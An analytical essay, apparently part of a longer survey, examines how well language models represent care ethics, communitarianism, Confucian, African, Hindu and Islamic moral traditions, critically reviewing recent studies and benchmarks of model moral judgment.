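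*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* reports clearer effects from a similar method. The study found separate internal directions for concerns such as care, loyalty and authority, and strengthening one of them shifted the models' moral outputs in predictable ways. This is good evidence that moral concepts inside a model can influence its answers. But these concerns are not ethical theories, so the result doesn't show which theory, if any, guided a given choice.

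### When an open argument hides a ranking

The tradition reflected in a model's explanation may not be the one that guided its choice. This complicates the difference between explicit and implicit ranking, because the woman gains little from disputing the model's stated reasons unless its advice depends on them.

Suppose the model tells her to go because she never promised her father to stay. She replies that she did promise. If the promise mattered to the advice, the model should now reconsider. If the larger benefit to her children determined the advice, the model may give another reason for her to go, perhaps that her father would release her from the promise. Both explanations would sound deontological and would hide the utilitarian ranking behind them.

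## Care and loyalty: the whistleblower's dilemma

Answering a trolley problem means accepting that there are only two options. Care ethicists object to that limit, and communitarians object when a dilemma treats a brother like any other person. Two studies from 2026 are relevant to these objections. In one, models nearly always answered that it was right to report a crime, and mentioned loyalty mostly when predicting what people would do. In the other, models proposed third options that readers preferred to ones people had written. Neither study asked a model to explain care ethics or communitarianism.

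### Jake and Amy

In Kohlberg's dilemma, a husband named Heinz must decide whether to steal a drug he cannot afford after the druggist refuses to lower the price. *Images of Relationship* (Gilligan, 2005), a reprinted chapter from her 1982 book *In a Different Voice*, compares the answers of two bright eleven-year-olds from the same class.

Jake thinks Heinz should steal the drug because a life is worth more than money. The druggist can earn another thousand dollars from rich patients, but Heinz cannot get his wife back. He calls the dilemma "sort of like a math problem with humans" and expects a judge to reach the same solution.

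Amy thought that Heinz shouldn't steal the drug and that his wife shouldn't die either. She suggested that he could borrow the money. If he went to jail, she said, his wife might get sicker again and have nobody to fetch more of the drug. She believed that if Heinz and the druggist talked for long enough, they would find another way, perhaps by letting Heinz pay later. Amy grew less sure of herself as the interviewer kept repeating the questions. She scored a full stage below Jake on Kohlberg's scale.

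Gilligan argues that Amy was answering a different question. The interviewer wanted to know whether Heinz should act, but Amy assumed he should and was working out how. Jake saw a conflict between life and property, whereas Amy saw a druggist who had failed to respond to someone in need. Gilligan adds that she chose a girl's answer to show how a scale can misrepresent people, not to prove a difference between the sexes.

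The same misreading could happen to a language model. Kasat and colleagues graded models on Kohlberg's stages, so a model that answered like Amy would probably have scored lower for it.

### Is care one consideration among others?

To a care ethicist, "life or property?" misstates Heinz's problem because it fixes the options and leaves out the people who could change them. Nel Noddings, who rejected an ethics of principles in her book *Caring*, held that caring is complete only when the other person receives it as care. Nobody in the dilemma has asked Heinz's wife what she wants. "Stay or go?" has the same fault in the case of the woman with the ailing father. It treats his wish that she stay as fixed, when the two could talk about what he is afraid of and whether he might move with her.

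One objection is that Amy dodges the question. In Kohlberg's full version of the story, Heinz has already tried to borrow the money and asked to pay later, and the druggist has refused. A care ethicist can reply that Heinz and the druggist can keep talking after one refusal. But talking sometimes fails, and then Heinz has to either steal the drug or go without it.

Another reply accepts more of care ethics but gives up its most distinctive claim. Someone could list everything Amy noticed (what prison would do to the marriage, the wife's continuing need for her husband, the druggist's responsibility) and weigh it alongside rights and consequences. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) do something similar in *MET*, which gives models a menu of 37 moral grounds, including care ethics, and has them pick the ones that suit the case. Peter Railton, who defended the sophisticated consequentialist, is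 a coauthor.

Gilligan has resisted being absorbed in this way. In a 1987 essay, she compared justice and care to the drawing that people can see as a duck or a rabbit, but not as both at once. In a later essay, *disrupting the story*, she writes that her original article was a disruption that was then "smoothed over, made less disruptive". Virginia Held, another leading care ethicist, treats care as the wider framework and places justice within it.

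The list is still useful to a tester. A rubric can give credit for identifying who depends on whom, which most care ethicists would want an answer to include. But it would also need a separate criterion for whether the model questions the options, because a model could meet every other criterion while treating the case as Jake did.

### Obligations nobody chose

Communitarians start from a person's membership in groups such as families. In *Justice*, the philosopher Michael Sandel distinguishes three kinds of moral responsibility. Natural duties, such as not being cruel, are owed to everyone and don't require consent. Voluntary obligations, such as promises, are owed to particular people and come from consent. Obligations of solidarity are also owed to particular people but don't require consent, as when a sister has obligations to her brother because she is his sister.

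Sandel illustrates the third kind with two pairs of brothers. William Bulger, the president of the University of Massachusetts, would not help the authorities find his brother Whitey, a gang leader wanted for murder. David Kaczynski recognised his brother's ideas in the Unabomber's manifesto and went to the FBI. People disagree about which man acted well. Sandel argues that neither man's predicament makes sense as a moral dilemma unless loyalty to a brother has moral weight.

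Alasdair MacIntyre gives a deeper reason in *After Virtue*. People are born as somebody's child and as members of a town or nation, and they inherit debts and obligations with these roles. He calls these a moral starting point and adds that people may criticise the communities that formed them. A faithful account of his view ought to mention that he rejected the label "communitarian". Confucian and African thinkers have their own accounts of why relationships create duties.

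Critics answer that people can be born into bad families and unjust nations, and that a tie they did not choose cannot oblige them to do wrong. Many defenders of loyalty accept such a limit. *Dirac's Dilemma of the Economy of Inheritance* (2026) summarises the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's middle position, that special responsibilities to family are real and weighty but cannot entirely override impartial considerations.

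So a communitarian has to count "he is my brother" as a reason to protect a violent brother, but other reasons can defeat it.

### Would you report your brother?

*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas*, which Jiseon Kim and colleagues released in April 2026, tests a situation like the Bulgers'. Someone witnesses a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative commit an assault, a fraud or a burglary, at one of four levels of severity. The mildest assault is a shove in a hallway, and the worst puts the victim in hospital with fractures. The frauds range from padding a travel expense by $20 to padding a budget by $20,000.

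Six models, including GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Haiku, answered yes or no and gave a reason. There were 432 prompts for each of three questions:

| Question | Average share of "yes" answers |
|---|---|
| Is it right to report it? | above 0.9 |
| Do people report it? | around 0.5 |
| Do you report it? | above 0.9 |

For all three questions, the models' answers favored reporting more often as the crime got worse and less often as the relationship between culprit and witness got closer. Closeness affected the predictions about people most. A general tendency to answer yes can't explain the gap, because "yes" always meant reporting.

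The high averages don't show that the models ignored family ties. Minor crimes by relatives make up only 27 of the 432 prompts. A model that refused to report these but reported everything else would still average 0.94, and many communitarians would be comfortable with that policy.

The pattern also doesn't hold for every model. Kim and colleagues tried four variants of OLMo, an open model. One variant predicted that people report 75% of the time but judged reporting right only 58% of the time, the opposite of the main pattern. They suggest that post-training may push models towards what people should do. But all four variants had already been through post-training, so comparing them can't show what post-training changed.

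### A reason or a prediction?

Two of o3-mini's answers show how a model can treat loyalty as a personal tie rather than a moral obligation. In both, a witness sees their best friend breaking into a house. When asked whether reporting the friend is right, o3-mini answered yes and wrote that "Personal relationships shouldn't outweigh the responsibility to act". When asked whether people report such things, it answered no, because people feel torn between a legal and moral obligation to report and their personal connection to the friend.

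The first answer openly ranks friendship below the duty to report, and a user can argue with that ranking. The second treats friendship as something opposed to morality, so loyalty only explains why people fail to do what is right. Sandel would say that the witness has a moral obligation to the friend as well as a duty to report. A model that mentioned loyalty only in answers of the second kind would be treating it as a fact about human psychology rather than a moral reason.

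Kim and colleagues found some evidence of this. They counted morally loaded words in the models' reasons, and words for loyalty made up a larger share when the models predicted behaviour than when they judged what was right. A trained classifier showed similar patterns.

But the word counts are crude. The dictionary counted no loyalty words in o3-mini's first answer, although the answer discusses what friendship should and shouldn't outweigh. The dictionary also counts "company" and "family" as loyalty in any context, and it counts "betraying" as loyalty but "betrayal" as fairness.

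The "care" category has even less to do with care ethics. It includes the words "harm", "victim", "attack" and "punched", so a model that recommends reporting a brother because he hurt someone scores highly on care. The category comes from Moral Foundations Theory, where care roughly means sensitivity to suffering, kindness and protection (*Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models*, 2025).

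A small human check gives better evidence that the models undervalue something. Four annotators judged whether the witness *should* report in 80 of the cases. Kim and colleagues used these judgments to check the models' predictions of what people *do*, and found an average error of 0.25. Comparing answers to two different questions is a flaw in the check, but the annotators' judgments can also be compared with the models' own judgments of what is right. If the predictions averaged about 0.5 in these cases too, the annotators' average can't have been higher than about 0.75. The models judged reporting right more than nine times in ten, so the annotators apparently saw good reasons for silence more often. But there were only four annotators, and they may sometimes have favored silence because the crime was trivial rather than because the culprit was family.

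Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, found a similar difference with another method. They took dilemmas in which someone could break a moral rule and changed one feature at a time. Replacing a stranger with someone close, such as a family member, made people 12.2 percentage points more willing to break the rule, while spelling out the benefits moved them by 8.3 points. Across 22 models, however, benefits had the largest average effect and relationships the smallest. The human figures cover only 20 scenarios, so the human ranking may not be reliable. Sauter and Schirmer also describe the effect of closeness as a possible "partiality bias", and calling it a bias takes sides against Sandel.

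None of this shows what models tell people who ask for help. An earlier version of Kim and colleagues' study, *Mind the Gap*, included the question "Would you advise them to report it?", but its abstract gives no separate result for advice. The 2026 paper omits the question.

Open-ended advice may be much less stern. *Recognition Without Authorization* (Van Nuenen, 2026) compared four models' advice with the advice Reddit users endorsed on 11,565 posts about relationships. The models identified many of the same problems as people did. But on posts about abuse or threats to safety where commenters largely agreed, the models recommended leaving only about half as often as the commenters did. This pattern doesn't reflect care ethics either, because Gilligan's account of mature care includes care for oneself, and she would not want a woman to preserve a relationship that endangers her.

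### A third option

In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (June 2026), Choi, Yang and colleagues tested something closer to what Amy did. They collected 307 two-option dilemmas, about half adapted from film plots and the rest about AI systems, and added two alternatives to each. A *compromise* keeps something important from both sides, as Heinz might by taking the drug and leaving all the money he has. A *reframed alternative* changes the structure of the problem, for example by asking the town to press the druggist for a payment plan.

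People and models both often chose an additional option when one was offered. When people had written the alternatives, other people chose one 60% of the time, and 15 models did so 41% of the time on average. When GPT-5 had written them, people chose one 62% of the time, but the models' average doubled to 82%. The two sets covered different dilemmas, so these figures are not directly comparable. Still, people chose from both sets at about the same rate, so it is unlikely that GPT-5's alternatives were twice as good. Models may be more likely to choose text that resembles their own.

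The prompt also affected the models' choices. The main prompt included an instruction to consider whether an option helps to resolve the conflict. When Choi and colleagues retested 12 models with a neutral prompt, all 12 chose the alternatives less often. Claude Opus 4.5's rate, for instance, fell from 66% to 53%.

Choi and colleagues also compared alternatives that people wrote with alternatives from three models. Readers picked the better of two, and trained raters used checklists:

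| Measure | People | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen 3.5 122B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compromises, overall win rate (%) | 29.3 | 58.0 | 57.2 | 57.2 |
| Reframed alternatives, overall win rate (%) | 23.7 | 67.7 | 55.2 | 53.5 |
| Reframed alternatives, win rate on feasibility (%) | 43.0 | 43.8 | 59.3 | 33.8 |
| Checklist: changes the structure of the dilemma (0–100) | 60.0 | 90.0 | 77.5 | 84.0 |
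| Checklist: others could realistically cooperate (0–100) | 67.0 | 77.5 | 72.8 | 68.3 |

The last two rows are for reframed alternatives. The models did far better than people at changing the structure of a dilemma, but their lead was much smaller on whether the other people involved would go along with the new plan. Amy's solution needs that cooperation, because it works only if the druggist relents.

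The human writers may also have been easy to beat, and some of the models' advantage is probably more polished writing. The writers were graduate students or graduates who had to cover at least 15 dilemmas in about two hours, or around eight minutes for each pair of alternatives. They needed only enough English for the task, but native speakers judged their work.

The study answers part of the care ethicist's objection. When asked, a model can find an alternative to the two options in a dilemma, usually at least as well as an educated person working quickly. But the researchers told the models to find an alternative, whereas Amy looked for one while an adult kept steering her back to the original question. In Zhu and Lazar's checklists, models added practical suggestions such as asking an editor for help, which is some reason to expect that they would also look for alternatives unprompted.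 Nobody has measured how often they do so in dilemmas like Heinz's.

The required answer format is a more basic problem. Each alternative had to be a single action in 25 words or fewer, and each compromise needed an explicit rule, such as a threshold or a priority. These requirements fit Jake's treatment of the dilemma as a maths problem much better than Amy's reliance on a conversation whose outcome she couldn't know in advance. "Talk to the druggist again, and keep talking" would probably have lost marks for lacking a mechanism.

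People given a third option can also still choose according to the original values. Choi and colleagues labelled the values behind each choice and found that, when alternatives were added, the share of people's choices that reflected care rose by only 0.1 percentage points in the dilemmas from films and fell by 2.9 points in the dilemmas about AI systems.

### How little anyone has tested

Almost no research directly tests whether models represent care ethics faithfully. Several studies use the term for something simpler. *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) adds care ethics and a psychologist's list of basic values to a prompt, then measures whether 12 models give the expected verdicts more often. *CounterMoral* (2026) represents care ethics with one-word judgments, such as "thoughtfulness" for making a list of special dates. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained a model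 to argue from care ethics but did not check whether its arguments were faithful to that tradition.

*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) makes the most explicit attempt to represent competing traditions, using a panel of five philosophical characters. GPT-4.1 mini played all five, including a care ethicist based on Noddings, and its answers helped the researchers find contested dilemmas. The care ethicist did behave differently from the others, consistently favouring the opposite outcome to the utilitarian in 128 of 657 dilemmas (19%). But the instructions required a yes or a no and forbade the character to refuse, abstain or hedge. Under those rules, Amy, who thought that Heinz shouldn't steal the drug and that his wife shouldn't die, could have given only the first half of her answer. The researchers warn against treating the characters as authoritative representations of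 their traditions.

Western communitarianism has had even less attention. The closest measures in these studies are the counts of loyalty words and one question in Choi and colleagues' virtue ethics checklist, which asks whether an alternative strengthens the agent's community. GPT-5 scored 94 on that question and people scored 74. Neither measure tests whether a model can represent Sandel's view that a person can have obligations to a brother without having agreed to them.

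## One dilemma in several languages: Confucian, African and South Asian ethics

The *Analects* has its own whistleblower's dilemma. In passage 13.18, a governor tells Confucius about a man in his district so upright that he testified against his father for stealing a sheep. Confucius answers that among upright people where he comes from, fathers and sons cover up for each other, and that he finds uprightness in this. The models that Jiseon Kim and colleagues tested would usually have sided with the governor.

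A model can disagree with Confucius and still represent him faithfully, but only if it can explain why he called a son upright for staying silent about his father's theft. Nobody appears to have tested that directly. Researchers have instead given models the same dilemmas in several languages, asked models to choose from a list of moral theories, and trained one model to counsel people in the spirit of ubuntu, a southern African idea that people become fully human through one another. The first two kinds of study sort moral reasoning into mostly Western categories, which can hide the differences researchers are looking for.

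### Two positions under the wrong labels

Many scholars read Confucius as a virtue ethicist, and uprightness is a trait of character. But a model that fills in the rest from Aristotle might reason that an honest and just person tells the truth about a theft, conclude that the virtuous son testifies, and so wrongly present the governor's view as the Confucian one.

That reasoning leaves out the relationship between the thief and the witness. In *Analects* 13.18, what counts as upright depends on that relationship, and each has an obligation to the other. Roger Ames and Henry Rosemont call Confucian thought *role ethics* for this reason. Their account starts from people's roles as sons, mothers and neighbours rather than from traits that anyone could have.

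The loyalty also has limits. Mencius, the most influential early Confucian after Confucius, considered what the sage-king Shun would do if his father killed someone. Shun would not stop the judge from making the arrest, but he would give up the throne, carry his father to the coast and live there happily. So a son may protect his father, but not by using his power as king. Critics from Han Fei in the third century BCE to some Chinese philosophers today have thought the Confucians still excuse too much.

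The second position comes from Thaddeus Metz's *Toward an African Moral Theory* (2007), which looks for one principle behind moral judgments that are common in sub-Saharan Africa. Metz settles on the principle that an action is right insofar as it produces harmony and reduces discord. People are in harmony when they share a way of life and think of themselves as "we", and when they show goodwill by caring about how each other's lives go.

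In his later work, Metz says explicitly that people should honour harmonious relationships, which is different from creating as many of them as possible. A model could easily summarise him as wanting whichever outcome contains the most harmony, because he writes in an earlier paper of "producing" harmony, which sounds like a consequentialist's goal. But in that same paper he considers a principle of promoting well-being and rejects it.

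Promoting harmony and honouring it can lead to different judgements when discord with some people would increase harmony overall. Suppose a village would become much closer if everyone united in shunning one unpopular family. Someone who judges acts only by the total harmony they produce could approve of this, but someone who honours harmony could not, because shunning the family is a refusal to live in harmony with them.

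Metz also lists judgments he thinks are more common in Africa than in the West, such as that leaders should seek consensus rather than simply outvote dissenters. On a theory like this, it matters how the woman with the ailing father makes her decision. She might talk it over with him until both can accept her going, or she might leave without telling him and send the same wages home. A summary that mentions only the wages and the father's comfort would leave out what is wrong, on such a theory, with leaving without telling him.

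Metz's principle is open to a similar complaint. Some critics think that looking for a single principle of right action already forces African thought into a Western form.

### Thirteen models, six languages

In *One Model, Many Morals*, first released in September 2025 and since updated to cover newer models, University of Michigan researchers put moral questions to 13 open models in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. Two of the four sets of questions were originally in English. The third was *CMoralEval*, which Yu, Leng and colleagues (2024) compiled to test Chinese models. The researchers machine-translated all three. The fourth, UniMoral, needed no translation because people had judged its dilemmas separately in each language.

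The models matched people's judgments best in English, even on UniMoral. Their weighted F1 scores on UniMoral were 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?* (2025), which introduced UniMoral, reported a similar order for three small models.

The Hindi score is suspiciously low. In UniMoral, models choose between two actions, and a model that always chose the same one would score about 0.33 if the right answers were evenly split. Many of the Hindi answers may therefore have been unusable, or the model may have kept choosing one option. Neither problem has much to do with ethics. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) describes a related case in which the ranking of two versions of a model reversed in Hindi, mainly because one was better at answering in the language of the question.

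The results on the Chinese questions are also hard to interpret because the paper's introduction ranks English first, while its detailed results rank Russian first, with a score of only 0.51. The models had to judge whether a given action was right, so if right and wrong actions were about equally common, 0.51 is close to what guessing would score.

A different verdict in another language doesn't have to reflect a different moral outlook. In one published example, a person stops exercising because their trainer is taking a break after overworking herself. The model accepted this excuse in English, Chinese, Russian and Spanish, but rejected it in Arabic because the trainer could no longer train effectively, so there was no point in continuing with her. That reason supports the excuse, so the Arabic verdict looks confused, and it would be a mistake to attribute it to Arab ethics.

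### Utilitarian in Chinese, deontological in Hindi?

The researchers also examined how the best-performing model, Qwen3.5-27B, explained its judgments. A language model scored each explanation on ten ethical frameworks: utilitarianism, deontology, virtue ethics, egoism, care ethics, social contract theory, rights-based ethics, relativism, natural law and divine command theory, which holds that morality rests on God's commands.

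Utilitarianism had the largest share in five of the six languages, between 0.38 and 0.56. In Hindi, deontology led with 0.38. Divine command theory never exceeded 0.03. The researchers conclude that changing the language changes a model's verdicts a good deal but its moral reasoning much less.

Part of that convergence comes from the prompts, many of which named a theory. In one Hindi prompt, the researchers told the model that it was an expert in utilitarian ethics and asked which of two actions was best for overall welfare. In a Chinese one, they explained deontology before asking whether an excuse was reasonable. Since they used matching prompts in all six languages, some of the same theories should appear in all six sets of explanations.

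A further problem is that none of the ten frameworks is Confucian, Buddhist, Hindu or African. The researchers note that the Chinese explanations were spread across several frameworks and did not clearly emphasise harmony or the collective. But the judge had no category for harmony, so it would have had to divide the credit for any explanation that appealed to harmony among care ethics, virtue ethics and the social contract, and the result would look just as spread out.

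The Hindi result shows the opposite risk. The researchers find it broadly consistent with a South Asian emphasis on duty and community. South Asia does have a tradition of duty. In the Bhagavad Gita, the warrior Arjuna does not want to fight his own relatives and teachers, and Krishna tells him to do his duty without attachment to the results.

Kant also thought that duty doesn't depend on results. But Arjuna has this duty, his *dharma*, because he is a warrior, and a merchant would have a different one. Krishna's argument also relies on the claim that the self survives the death of the body. The judge's definition of deontology mentions only rules, duties and Kant, so an explanation based on *dharma* would get the same label as one based on the categorical imperative.

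The lead in Hindi may not be reliable either. On 20 Hindi explanations, the judge's framework scores differed from an expert's by 0.14 on average, twice the error in English. If the ten scores add up to 1, they average only 0.10, so errors of this size could change which framework comes first.

The researchers also traced phrases in the answers of another model, OLMo-2-32B, back to its training data. About 89% of the web documents that matched its Chinese answers were in Chinese, and most came from the Chinese-speaking world. The researchers infer that similar moral reasoning can emerge from different training text. But the method looks for exact matches, and a Chinese phrase will nearly always match a Chinese document. The framework scores also came from a different model, Qwen, so the study doesn't show both similar reasoning and different training text for any single model.

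### Why a language is a poor stand-in for a tradition

The researchers say they don't treat language as a direct proxy for culture. Language is an even worse proxy for an ethical tradition. A question in Chinese may come from a Confucian, a Buddhist, a Christian or a Marxist. Many Hindi speakers are Muslims, and most Hindus in Tamil Nadu or West Bengal speak a language other than Hindi at home. Arabic speakers include Christians as well as followers of several Islamic legal schools. A tradition can also span several languages. Confucian thought has a long history in Korean, Japanese and Vietnamese, and Metz wrote his paper in English.

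Changing the language also changes things unrelated to ethics, including how well the model understands the question. Translation can also distort meaning. Amugongo, Bidwell and Mwatukange (2025), in *Enriching Moral Perspectives on AI*, point out that translators render "trust" as *gbekele* in Yoruba, which means dependability, and as *tshepa* in Tswana, which means an expectation that others will behave responsibly.

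Their survey of 157 people from 25 African countries, all with a professional or educational interest in AI, also gives reason not to expect a single African answer. Respondents often put communal relations above individual freedoms, but their attitudes to individualism varied with the country they grew up in and whether they had moved abroad.

A tester can separate the effects of language and tradition by varying both. The tester would give the model the case of the stolen sheep in English, Chinese and Korean, and in each language ask once for its own view and once for the Confucian view. If only the model's own view changed with the language, its account of the Confucian view would be stable. If that account changed too, at least one version would probably be wrong.

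### A menu of 37 grounds

In *MET*, released in July 2026, Lee and colleagues tried to make models reason in ways that suit a user's culture. The model chooses from 37 "grounds" in the user's language, then uses its choices to reason and answer in that language. Some grounds are ethical theories, such as deontology, care ethics and contractarianism. Others are lists of values from psychology or general techniques such as step-by-step reasoning.

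To test the method, the researchers adapted English dilemmas to Chinese, Hindi, Korean, Malay and Spanish settings and had native speakers check the results. For example, they replaced Amazon with a Korean company such as Naver. This improves on direct translation. Each dilemma describes a character's values, and the model has to work out whether that character would find an action acceptable.

In one case, an Oregon fire chief let off-duty firefighters take wood from trees they had cut down. The character believes in strict ethics for public servants and also in forgiving honest mistakes, so the correct answer is that the character would be torn about punishing the chief. Qwen3-4B, a small model, picked ten grounds but explicitly used only two. Both favoured upholding standards, and the model answered that punishment was acceptable.

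Lee and colleagues therefore added training. They had each model reason through invented dilemmas of the same kind, kept the reasoning that led to correct answers, and trained the model on it. These are the average scores (macro-F1) on the adapted dilemmas:

| Model | Without grounds | With grounds | With grounds and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 58.81 | 58.75 | 62.80 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.70 | 61.29 | 64.04 |
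| Gemma3-4B | 60.95 | 57.11 | 64.75 |

The grounds alone barely helped the Qwen models and made Gemma worse. With training, all three models improved, by 3.7 points on average. The largest gain was 12.9 points, for Qwen3-8B in Malay.

Moral theory explains only part of the improvement. The trained Qwen3-4B scored 61.37 when given no grounds, which preserved about two thirds of its gain. In Korean, Hindi and Malay, it scored 57.93 with grounds picked by a model and 55.90 with grounds picked at random.

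The correct answer depends on the character's stated values, so the scores measure how well a model judges from a viewpoint it has just read about, rather than how faithfully it represents a culture. That skill would help the woman with the ailing father more if she described what her father's Confucian friends believe than if she needed the model to tell her.

The list of grounds has no Confucian, Buddhist, Hindu or African theory, which leads to an odd interpretation of the results. Contractarianism was among the most useful grounds in Korean and Chinese, and Lee and colleagues take this as a sign of Confucian values, in which they say people understand obligations as mutual "relational contracts". But contractarianism derives obligations from a bargain between self-interested people, while the son in Analects 13.18 owes his father loyalty because he is his son, without any bargain between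 them.

There are also simpler explanations. With 37 grounds and six languages, there are 222 combinations, so some will show large gains by chance, and it is easy to find a cultural explanation for those afterwards. For example, relation-based authority came first in Spanish, and the researchers linked it to Latin American family values. If it had come first in Korean, it would have looked even more Confucian.

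Another experiment by Lee and colleagues counts against the cultural reading. Training in Chinese raised the Korean score by only 0.8 points, and training in Korean lowered the Chinese score by 0.4. Training in Korean or Hindi, which have similar grammar but little shared moral philosophy, raised the other's score by 2.1. Lee and colleagues conclude that these transfers follow linguistic rather than cultural similarity.

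### Karabo, an ubuntu counsellor

Other researchers have tried to build a tradition into a model. *An Ubuntu-Guided Large Language Model Framework for Cognitive Behavioral Mental Health Dialogue* (Forane, Ezugwu and colleagues, 2026) describes Karabo, a counselling chatbot for South Africans. Cognitive behavioural therapy teaches people to question unhelpful thoughts and return to rewarding activities. Ordinary versions might include exercise or keeping a journal, whereas an ubuntu version would include prayer or time with family, and questions about how relatives see the problem.

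Forane and colleagues selected 5,711 exchanges from artificial conversations between counsellors and clients, then had an older GPT model rewrite the counsellor's replies in five steps. The model added ubuntu, simplified the English, removed clinical terms, and added Bible verses and African proverbs where they seemed to fit. The researchers trained GPT-4o mini on the rewritten exchanges. They acknowledge that the older model learned about ubuntu from mostly Western data, so its replies only approximate how a counsellor guided by ubuntu would speak.

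The paper is also unclear about which account of ubuntu the rewriting used. Its theory section names three constructs: connectedness, competency and consciousness. The section on rewriting refers to the same "3Cs" but explains them as control, commitment and challenge, which come from resilience research and are not about community.

Three psychologists rated samples of the rewritten conversations. On a five-point scale, their average ratings were 3.82 for the step that added ubuntu and simpler language, 3.86 for the proverbs and 2.36 for the Bible verses. In one remark, they said they would generally keep religious comments out of psychological practice.

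Forane and colleagues attribute the low rating to the secular habits of Western psychology. That may be part of the reason, but they also describe two of the psychologists as grounded in African psychology. Perhaps the verses were unwelcome. The rewriting was based on the assumption that clients were Christian, because most South Africans are, but a Christian majority doesn't make scripture part of ubuntu.

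The researchers tested Karabo on nine invented cases, without real users, and had a program score its replies for naturalness, clarity and coherence. Most scores were above 0.9, but a chatbot could earn them without any knowledge of ubuntu. The researchers judged the ubuntu content themselves and found that Karabo often encouraged people to turn to family, friends and faith. However, a model without the special training might also tell a lonely person to talk to someone they trust.

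In one case, the conflict is close to the one in the woman's dilemma. The user wants to try music, which doesn't meet the family's standards, and is afraid of being cast out. Karabo replies that "It's important to do things that make you happy and feel good", even if other people want something else. It later suggests talking to a trusted relative, and approves when the user thinks of a supportive older sister. Suggesting a relative fits ubuntu well, but the chatbot's advice starts with personal happiness.

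Forane and colleagues recognise the problem and propose a better reply, in which Karabo says that the family values the user and asks how they could work together to bridge the gap. This is closer to Metz's view because it treats the relationship as something to repair, not as an obstacle. But it assures a frightened person of the family's goodwill, though nobody in the conversation has evidence of it. Harmony in Metz's sense needs goodwill from both sides, so a more faithful reply would first ask whether that goodwill exists.

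### Positions without a test

Direct tests of Buddhist and Hindu ethics seem to be missing too. Ghasemi and Crowley (2025) don't test language models, but in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* they argue that designers of AI agents should look beyond the usual three Western theories. They suggest training agents in role obligations inspired by the Confucian idea of *ren*, or humaneness, and favouring minimal, reversible actions in the spirit of the Daoist *wu-wei*, or non-forcing. These are good suggestions for designing agents, but an agent that prefers reversible actions may still be unable to describe Daoism.

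As a first test, Kierans and colleagues could extend their test of hidden premises and conclusions to Chinese, African and Buddhist ethics without much difficulty, because the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has articles on all three. This would show whether models can restate arguments that academic philosophers have already written in English. A Zulu elder or a Buddhist monk might give a different account, and a model that agreed with them would lose marks if the answer key came from the encyclopedia.

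## Several schools within one tradition: tests on Islamic law

For more than a thousand years, Muslim jurists have recorded which school of law holds which position, and why. This makes Islamic law a good test of whether models reflect disagreement within a tradition. There are often several answers to a question about "the Islamic view", and a model that gives only one implicitly ranks the schools.

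### Four schools and their disputes

Most Muslims are Sunni, and Sunni Islam has four main schools of law: Hanafi, Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali. All four draw on the Qur'an, on hadith (reports of what the prophet Muhammad said and did), on scholarly consensus and on analogy. They often agree, and where they differ, they generally accept each other's rulings as legitimate. Shia Muslims have their own schools.

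*Sacred or Synthetic?* (Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a funeral prayer for someone whose body is elsewhere. The schools agree that Muhammad once prayed this way for the Najashi, the ruler of Abyssinia, but they draw different conclusions from it. The Shafi'i and Hanbali schools consider the prayer part of Islamic practice. The Hanafi and Maliki schools do not, because they think the Prophet had a special privilege. The other two schools reply that this claim needs evidence.

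Other disputes have larger consequences. In the Hanafi school, an adult woman can contract her own marriage, and her guardian, usually her father, can only object. In the other three schools, a marriage without a guardian is invalid. Scholars within a single school can also disagree. Abu Hanifa, after whom the Hanafi school is named, held the more permissive view, but by some accounts his two most famous students required the guardian's permission.

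### Eight hundred questions with four right answers

Abdelaal, Al Haffar and colleagues (2026), in *IslamicMMLU*, used such disputes to find out which school a model follows by default. They wrote 800 multiple-choice questions in Arabic in which each of the four options is correct according to a different school. Neither the question nor the options name a school, and the model must answer with a single letter. One question asks for the ruling when a previously married woman wants to marry without a guardian.

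A model with no default should choose each school about 200 times. The researchers measured the departure from that with a chi-squared statistic, which is 0 for a perfectly even split:

*χ² = the sum, over the four schools, of (times chosen − 200)² ÷ 200*

They tested 26 models, which also answered 3,200 ordinary questions about Islamic law:

| Model | Ordinary questions correct (%) | Choices when all options were correct |
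|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.1 | almost even (χ² = 0.32) |
| GPT-5.1 | 81.5 | Hanbali 35.6% of the time |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 72.7 | uneven (χ² = 16.06) |
| Arabic-specialised models | 59.5–77.4 | Hanafi 32–33% of the time |

The models did not all favour the same school. Those with higher overall benchmark scores tended to choose more evenly among the schools, although Claude Opus 4.5 was an exception.

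The reported statistics don't fit together, however. Abdelaal and colleagues write that only Claude Opus 4.5's preference remained significant after correcting for testing 26 models. But if GPT-5.1 chose one school for 35.6% of 800 questions, its χ² would be at least 48, three times as high as Claude's. The two statements are compatible only if fewer than about 250 of GPT-5.1's answers counted. The figures for particular models are therefore less reliable than the general finding that defaults differ between models, which probably holds.

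The design still measures implicit ranking more cleanly than a free-text answer does. *AI and Authenticity in Islamic Research* (2026) compared written answers and found that Gemini and Claude were the most consistent on Islamic law, while ChatGPT, DeepSeek and others sometimes simplified rulings on which schools differ. To grade written answers, someone has to decide when a summary is too simple, or whether giving one school three sentences and another only one amounts to favouritism. A single-letter answer doesn't need that interpretation, and because no option is wrong, a grader doesn't have to separate mistakes from preferences.

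The researchers shuffled the options, so a habit of choosing the first one would not create a false preference for any school. But the habit could hide a real preference, because a model that answered "A" every time would look almost perfectly impartial. Asking each question several times with the options in different orders would reveal the habit.

The options also aren't equally distinct. In the marriage question, the marriage is valid under the Hanafi option and invalid or void under the other three. A model that picked at random between "valid" and "invalid" would choose the Hanafi option half the time, and a model that followed the majority would never choose it. Neither model would choose each school a quarter of the time, even though neither favours a particular school.

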